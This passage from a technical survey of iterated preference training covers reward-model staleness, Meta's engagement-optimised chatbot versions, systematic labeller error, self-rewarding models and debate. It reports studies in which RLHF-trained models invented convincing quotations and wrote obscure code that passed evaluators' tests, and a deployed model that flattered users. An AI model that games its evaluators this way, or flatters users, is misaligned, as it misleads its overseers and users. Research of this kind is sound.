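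Restarting policy training is useful when the reward model has improved. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes SAVE, a method that updates a reward model with feedback derived from the policy's own outputs. Training the policy and reward model together beat ordinary training with a fixed reward model. Training a fresh policy against the improved reward model worked better still.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

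The longest production record comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions date from March 2024 to March 2025, and the first seven came before the public launch in July 2024.

The target was engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the product. Engagement is not the same as quality or users' interests, since people may return to a character because it is good company, flatters them or is hard to leave. Even the trained annotators, whose choices supplied the main reward, ranked responses by how engaging they were.

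In each cycle, Meta sampled conversations from users and internal testers, and annotators compared responses. Meta trained reward models on all the comparisons collected so far and used them to select good responses to recent prompts. It then trained a new chat model, starting again from Llama 3.1 70B but with better data than in the previous cycle. The model went through supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses, a small amount of DPO, and then online reinforcement learning.

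Human comparisons before the launch suggest that small gains added up. Versions 3 to 7 each beat the previous version only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those five steps imply that version 7 would beat version 2 about 56% of the time. Against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7, which implies about 58% for the same matchup. The closeness of these two estimates suggests that the wins over previous versions did not come from circular preferences.

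After the launch, Meta tested each new version against the existing one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in which a user was active, and depth is the amount of activity among users who were active. In the table, an asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's.

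| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
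| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight deployed versions beat the baseline on both measures, but their detailed results are slightly weaker. Each measure rose in seven versions, though not the same seven, and only four versions had clear gains on both.

Some of these gains came from image generation rather than preference training. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, about as much as the version's whole gain. In version 10 the model began offering images unprompted, which Meta considers the main reason for that version's improvement. Total engagement also grew over the period, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates do not fully explain this.

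Version 12 is a clear example of over-optimisation with real users. Its reward-model win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. Breadth did not change noticeably, and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model, and was producing outputs that the reward model could not score reliably. Regularly renewing the reward model had not prevented this, because a policy can still over-optimise within a single round.

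The team then set a limit of 65% for the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large difference in win rate between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The difference between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. Neither rule has much support, because the team had only one failure to learn from.

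**How quickly a reward model goes out of date**

Meta measured how often its reward models agreed with annotators on later batches of comparisons. These results cover existing conversations in which annotators judged the final response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Latest batch used in training | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
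| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but 57.2% on comparisons from less than a month later. In live chats with annotators, an old reward model's accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%, close to chance.

New outputs can produce comparisons that are harder or that are unlike the reward model's training data, and the table helps to separate these two problems. Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on good replies even after training on them, which suggests that those comparisons were harder. Meta's December comparisons differed from what the November reward model had learned, but they were not unusually hard, since the December model was as accurate on them as on older ones. Training on new comparisons fixed this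 second kind of error almost completely, assuming that Meta kept its test pairs out of training. Part of the difference may come from changes in users, characters and features rather than in the policy.

Fresh prompts also helped. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. With real users, the model trained on the newer prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

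The share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but accuracy on one of two coding benchmarks fell from 70% in version 8 to 56% in version 14. Meta found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict that reaction learned to favour flattery. The team did not optimise such predictions directly with reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. This protects against one obvious exploit, but the product's success still depended on engagement.

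### The cost of new labels

Renewing the reward model requires people to keep comparing outputs for as long as the policy keeps changing. This was cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Conversations take much longer to read. The comparisons for *Llama 2* averaged about 800 tokens, including the earlier turns. Even at one minute each, 1.4 million comparisons would take about 23,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Old comparisons are still somewhat useful when developers pool them, but they cannot replace judgements of the newest outputs.

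Meta's results suggest that collecting only one label per pair for training could save labour. Three annotators judged the same pairs, and the team trained reward models on different selections of their labels. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with unanimous annotators 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs. Testing still required more than one label per pair, because with a single random label, disagreement between annotators hid almost all of the improvement from training. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may need more agreement.

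Choosing pairs more carefully could save more labelling. The tenfold reduction that Asghari and colleagues achieved would cut a year of work to about five weeks. They also project that one million comparisons with their method would match one billion offline, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Their simulated judge was also more consistent over time than a changing group of people would be.

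Other methods try to update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose outputs are more likely under the current policy than under the original model. Regular retraining with these weights improved results on summaries and chat. Reweighting makes better use of old labels, but it cannot supply judgements about kinds of output the original model never wrote. SAVE uses new outputs, and it improved a reward model on six benchmarks where further training on old preferences brought only marginal gains. Without new human judgements, though, it cannot directly detect when people dislike something the reward model has learned to score highly.

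### Why gains flattened in simulation and continued in production

Wolf's gains flattened after about three rounds, while Meta still reported a 5% increase in depth with its fifteenth version. These results are compatible because the loops differed.

In the simulation, each round of the most reliable method renewed the reward model but started from the same small SFT model, ran for the same number of steps, and aimed for the same gold model's preferences. Renewal could only reduce the reward model's errors, so there was less to gain as those errors shrank. Each round also enlarged the pool of comparisons by a smaller proportion, from 100% in the second round to 50% in the third and about 33% in the fourth.

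Meta also improved several other parts of the loop. It did supervised fine-tuning on the best responses from a pool of models, some with 405 billion parameters, so a new version could start reinforcement learning from a better policy than the previous version did. It also added features, collected data to fix particular failures, and changed its reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meta measured each version's gain over the previous one, whereas Wolf and colleagues measured scores on one fixed scale. A series of gains does not show how close a product is to a limit, and a seven-day test may also reflect users' interest in something new.

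The simulated plateau therefore does not imply that human preference training stops helping after three rounds, and Meta's record does not show that renewing the reward model can by itself produce 15 rounds of improvement. The best-supported benefit of renewal is that it keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current outputs.

A reward model's accuracy here means how often it agrees with the labellers. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, because few of them checked the links. If the same people compare new replies every week, each new reward model will learn the same mistake.

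## When human judges cannot tell which output is better

Labellers can detect a broken web link by clicking it, but other mistakes are invisible to them. Suppose a model writes two messages to a landlord about a dripping tap. Both ask for a repair visit, but the second also cites clause 14 of the lease, which supposedly sets a seven-day deadline for repairs. The second message is better if the clause exists and worse if the model invented it, and a labeller who has not read the lease cannot tell which.

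A model that copies demonstrations is limited by what people can write. Training on human comparisons can usually take it further, because people can recognise better outputs than they can write. But once the outputs differ mainly in ways labellers can't check, new comparisons no longer provide information about quality and may favour the worse output.

### Random and systematic error

Some labelling errors come from haste or inattention and differ from person to person. Others come from a taste or blind spot that people share. The table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the better message in a hypothetical example of each. In the first, each labeller independently picks the better message 70% of the time. In the second, 60% of labellers prefer a message with an invented clause because it sounds authoritative, so each labeller has only a 40% chance of being right.

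| Labels per pair | Random error (each labeller right 70% of the time) | Systematic error (each labeller right 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

A reward model has much the same effect as voting because it pools many similar pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer the better message 70% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With enough pairs, the reward model learns the right order from one label per pair, which fits Meta's finding that single labels were sufficient. But if judges prefer the invented clause 60% of the time, the worse message scores 0.41 higher.

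Repetition then compounds the error. With β = 1 and the latest model as the reference, each round multiplies the odds of an invented clause by 1.5. If 10% of messages contain one at the start, 14% do after one round, 46% after five and 87% after ten. If labellers instead rejected invented clauses 70% of the time, the share would fall from 10% to 2% in two rounds, even though they would still be wrong 30% of the time. If they split evenly, the reward would be the same with or without an invented clause, and training would not change the share.

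### How often annotators agree

The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did the researchers in OpenAI's summarisation study. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If two people each pick the better output with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% would imply that each is right about 84% of the time. However, agreement rates can't show whether errors are independent, because labellers who all make the same mistake, such as falling for the invented clause, also agree with one another.

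Detecting shared errors requires a reliable answer to compare against. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, which averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the number of ratings varied and ties counted as "inaccurate", but it suggests that many sentences misled most of the people who checked them.

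In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience whether model-written programs were correct. Two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but an evaluator's judgement had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness. If correctness were the only thing linking the evaluators' judgements, the correlation between them would be 0.49², or 0.24, so they were evidently also responding to something else in common. Their judgements correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct.

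### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training exploits such shared errors. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for the problem, 34 on average.

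For the stories, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena preferences. The programming reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per story question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

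| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded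 actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less.

Later work has weakened the story results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw just the opening of each story, and 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. Training under these conditions can teach a model to be persuasive but not to answer correctly.

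Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories instead of truncated ones, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model and the original truncated stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original effect was also fragile. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

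In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team argue that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real labellers under time pressure can't check long sources either. This is true of some labelling work, but it means the story experiments show what happens when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to be right, rather than what preference training does by default.

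The criticisms weaken the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward stood in for human judgement, so the experiment is direct evidence that optimising for what people check can make what they don't check harder for them to see.

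### Agreeing with the user

Human judges can share an error even when the task is easy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches their own views. Models that learn this preference become sycophantic, affirming what a user believes at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

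Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes this worse. To a first approximation, agreement with the user becomes more common if the starting model's agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than its other responses. Suppose 30% of responses agree with a user's mistaken belief and score 0.2 higher on average. A round with β = 1 then raises their share by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or four percentage points. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement.

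A version of this problem reached ChatGPT's users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's early assessment covers several changes released together, so it does not establish how much of the effect came from the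 ratings.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Users who tried the new model in a small test seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. If people like being agreed with, we can't tell from their approval that a model agrees too much, however many of them test it.

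### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

One response to unreliable judges is to give their mistakes less power over the model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to replace bad demonstrations instead of training the policy on them directly. Each round of iterative label refinement (ILR) works like this:

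1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not see, so that it cannot simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace a demonstration when the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of about 15% of the dataset, starting with the choices the judge is most confident about.
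5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pre-trained model on the revised dataset.

Ye and colleagues tested ILR on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, using smaller models to produce the flawed demonstrations and comparisons. ILR beat iterative DPO in all four settings. The table gives accuracy on grade-school maths problems, where a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one.

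| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on pairs of a demonstration and a model answer | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO with a loss designed for noisy labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

DPO improved the model when the comparisons were reliable. When they were unreliable, a weak KL penalty led to over-optimisation, and a strong one kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in its demonstrations. The noise-tolerant loss is designed for labels that flip at random, but the small judge's mistakes were systematic. The third row shows a decline even with the same kind of comparison as ILR, so ILR's advantage seems to come from how it uses the comparisons.

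A wrong choice in ILR adds one bad example to the dataset, but it does not create a reward that training can optimize beyond anything the judge has seen. Starting each round from the pre-trained model also discards the previous policy's errors, as restarting did in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. The judge is still necessary, because replacing demonstrations without comparing them made the models worse.

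By the same mechanism, ILR should stop working once the judge accepts as many bad replacements as good ones. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can change the number of correct demonstrations. Suppose that in 150 of these pairs only the new answer is right, and in 100 only the demonstration is. A judge who is right 60% of the time accepts 90 of the good replacements and 40 of the bad ones, a gain of 50. As the dataset improves, good replacements become rarer. With 80 pairs of the first kind and 120 of the second, the same judge accepts 48 good replacements and 48 bad ones, for no gain.

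A shared bias is worse. If the judge usually prefers invented lease clauses, ILR will fill the dataset with them, and the rule that favours confident choices will add the most convincing ones first. ILR slows the amplification of systematic errors but is still limited by what the judge can recognise.

A test with people supports the main result. Workers had a minute or two to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, ILR kept improving the model, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. Workers chose fewer model answers in the second round, which could mean the answers had become harder to judge or fewer of them were better. The results resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably better judges than intended. Ye and colleagues did not test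 PPO with a separate reward model.

### Helping people to judge

The alternative is to make the judges better. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Jain and colleagues note that these critiques sometimes describe problems that do not exist. They add that CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding bugs, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

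Splitting a task into parts has had disappointing results so far. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without any.

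Despite that small gain, people did worse with help on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, where human judgment matters most. Their accuracy on these was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. Assistance had made their errors more like the model's. This was not a clean test of splitting questions into subtasks, though, because the comparison between conditions was observational, and on one dataset Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

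Judges' accuracy seems to depend on what the assistant shows them. In the fact-checking study, an AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time. Handing the sentences it was unsure about to unassisted people raised this to 89.3%, and giving those people its search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. Showing them its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust it too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as the people gained practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which assisted judges had no overall advantage.

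In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was 15 points for people with mainstream views about COVID-19, but under 5 points and not statistically significant for sceptics.

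*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, one true and one false. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it. When the researchers combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

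People who had read a debate were still wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The researchers got the voting result by regrouping judgements from the other experiments, not by running a new one. Every question also had a true answer and a debater assigned to defend it, but two outputs from the same model may share a mistake that neither debater has a reason to mention.

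Even so, raising accuracy from 41% to 58% could matter more for training than the modest final figure suggests. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it changes the score difference from 0.35 in favour of the wrong answer to 0.31 in favour of the right one, so every later round would push the model towards the right answer. None of these debate experiments trained a model on the resulting judgements. Collecting enough of them would also be slow. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, and at that pace the 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* would take more than 140 years of full-time work.

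## Letting the model judge its own outputs

A language model can compare two answers in seconds and for far less than a person costs. If its judgements were good enough, developers could collect new preferences on the newest outputs in every round, and human skill would no longer limit the ranking. The risk is that the model's judgements contain the same mistakes as its answers. For example, a model may wrongly cite clause 14 of a lease in a message and then score the message higher for the citation.

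### A model that grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model needs better-than-human feedback to become better than people. It identifies two bottlenecks in the usual method: the skill of the human judges limits the reward model, and developers freeze the reward model before training the policy, so the two can't improve together. The paper proposes having one model both answer prompts and grade the answers. Grading is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading.

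They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a fine-tuned model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept its grades only where they put the answers in the same order as the people had. Each round of preference training then worked like this:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
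2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer out of five, three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. The researchers train the model on the pairs with DPO, and the result starts the next round.

The grading prompt tells the model to award one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organisation and expert quality. The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the model's grades agreed with human rankings. Before any training on grading examples, they agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that asked the model to choose one of five described levels of quality.

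Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning, so they ran only two rounds of preference training. The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Fine-tuned on answers and grading | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
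| After preference round 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After preference round 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates are now dated, but at the time they put the model ahead of an early version of GPT-4, which scored 15.8%. It is still interesting that the model's judging improved without any new grading examples, although the improvement was small. On a test set of about 190 prompts, the two rounds of self-training added 3.0 points of agreement, compared with 13.6 points from examples based on human rankings.

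Answers also more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not adjusted for length, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects quality. A blind human comparison on 50 prompts showed the same trend as GPT-4's judgements, but the paper's own authors did the judging, and length could have swayed them too. Over the two preference rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school maths and from 35.5% to 31.9% on trivia questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

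The loop also involved two outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, wrote the prompts, and the team used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training in each round.

### Training the judge as well

Researchers from Meta and two US universities suspected that self-rewarding loops stall because nothing trains the judge directly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), they gave the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of one answer and picks the more accurate one.

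In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most and had the meta-judge compare the judgements of that answer in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The best and worst judgements became a preference pair for training the judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers. To stop answers from getting longer, the researchers used the shortest answer with a near-top grade as the preferred one and the longest answer with a near-bottom grade as the rejected one.

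They ran four rounds on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and compared the method with self-rewarding under the same length control. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

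Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the doubts about length in the earlier study mostly don't apply here. Self-rewarding alone produced 10 of the 14 points. The approach also compared well with using an outside judge. A method that relied on a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data reached 38.8% from the same starting model.

The evidence for the meta-judge itself is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Tests of judging skill also show no clear benefit. On 170 pairs of answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the Llama model before any of this training. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last into the later rounds.

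Training the judge also made the meta-judge more biased. When two judgements gave different grades, the untrained meta-judge preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. When the grades were equal, its preference for the judgement shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say the meta-judge's positional bias held back further improvement in the third.

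### Lenient grades and shared mistakes

If a model grades all its own answers too generously by the same amount, it does little harm, because only the differences between scores matter in training. But those differences shrink or disappear when scores reach the top of the scale. If a judge adds two points to every answer but can't go above five, answers that deserve three, four and five all get five, and the comparison between them is lost. Song and colleagues found that every model they tested gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other grade.

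Uniform leniency would also matter if the developers mixed in answers from elsewhere, because a judge that favours its own style could reject a better answer by a person or another model. Models do not always show this bias, however. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models preferred stronger models' answers to their own.

A mistake that the model makes both when writing and when judging is harder to fix. Averaging 11 grades doesn't help, because every grade comes from a model that treats the nonexistent clause 14 as real.

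### What theory guarantees

There is a version of self-rewarding simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the model's score for an output is the logarithm of the probability it gives that output, so that r(x, y) = ln π(y | x). Putting this score into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

new π(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(ln π(y | x)/β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 and the latest model as the reference, each round squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to one.

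| Rounds completed | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | less than 0.1% |

The policy converges on whichever answer was most probable at the start, an effect that researchers call sharpening. According to Song and colleagues' summary, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that fine-tuning on the selected outputs is optimal for sharpening under certain coverage conditions. But even the most probable answer to a long question may be too improbable to appear among the samples.

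The guarantee covers only reaching the most probable answer, which may be wrong. In the example, accuracy rises from 40% to 89% if A is right, but falls from 35% to 11% if B is right. The same kind of majority vote let chess models outplay the people they had imitated, and it also fails when the most common answer is a mistake.

### The gain available in one round

A judge that does more than report the model's confidence needs a more general measure. The generation-verification gap, introduced earlier for best-of-n, also gives a bound on what a round of training can add. Write J(π) for the average quality of a policy's outputs, π_t for the policy at the start of the round, and π_t* for the distribution obtained by reweighting its outputs according to the judge's scores. Retraining tries to make the new policy, π_{t+1}, match π_t*. Let ε be the largest difference in average quality that this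 imperfect copying can leave. The total gain splits into two parts:

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = [J(π_t*) − J(π_t)] + [J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t*)] ≥ gap − ε

The first bracket is the gap, and the second is at least −ε. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly, and its judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 40 correct and 20 wrong ones pass, so 67% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 17 points. If retraining loses at most two points, accuracy rises by at least 15 points in that round.

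Song and colleagues recommend measuring the gap as well as accuracy before and after training, because training can raise accuracy for unrelated reasons. Two of their models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap allowed for, because they had learned to write the final answer in the format that the benchmark's scoring program expected.

### What Song and colleagues measured

The team tested base models, which have had no post-training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. The team compared several judging methods, including having the model give a probability that the answer was correct, reason before giving a verdict or a grade, or run a knockout tournament among the answers.

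With almost every method, the smallest models had no gap on maths problems, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the model reasoned before grading. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the writer, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

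Two other tasks, trivia and 4-by-4 Sudoku, gave very different results. The trivia came from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table gives accuracy and gap for three Qwen-2 models, using the better of two judging thresholds for trivia.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
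| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

For trivia, Song and colleagues reason that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise the right answer as to produce it. Sudoku is in principle ideal for self-judging, because checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. But only the largest models benefited, with Qwen-2 72B nearly tripling its accuracy. The ease of checking a task helps only if the model can carry out the check.

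### Why the gains stop

The researchers then repeated the round with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school maths. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave a probability of correctness without reasoning first, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

Pass@k rose with each round for small k but fell for large k, so the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model can't recognise rare correct answers and converges on wrong ones.

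A small calculation shows how both effects can come from one judge. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Suppose the model is right half of the time on one problem, and the judge accepts correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. On a second problem, the model is right 5% of the time, and the judge accepts a popular wrong answer twice as often as the correct one.

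| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on problem 1 | 50% | 89% |
| Correct on problem 2 | 5% | 0.7% |
| Average pass@1 | 27.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 67% |

After a few more rounds, the model answers problem 1 correctly almost every time and problem 2 almost never. The answers to each problem are then all alike, so the judge has nothing to choose between and the gap is zero. Accuracy levels off at 50%, the share of problems on which the judge preferred the right answer. A perfect judge could have solved nearly all the problems by choosing from the original model's samples.

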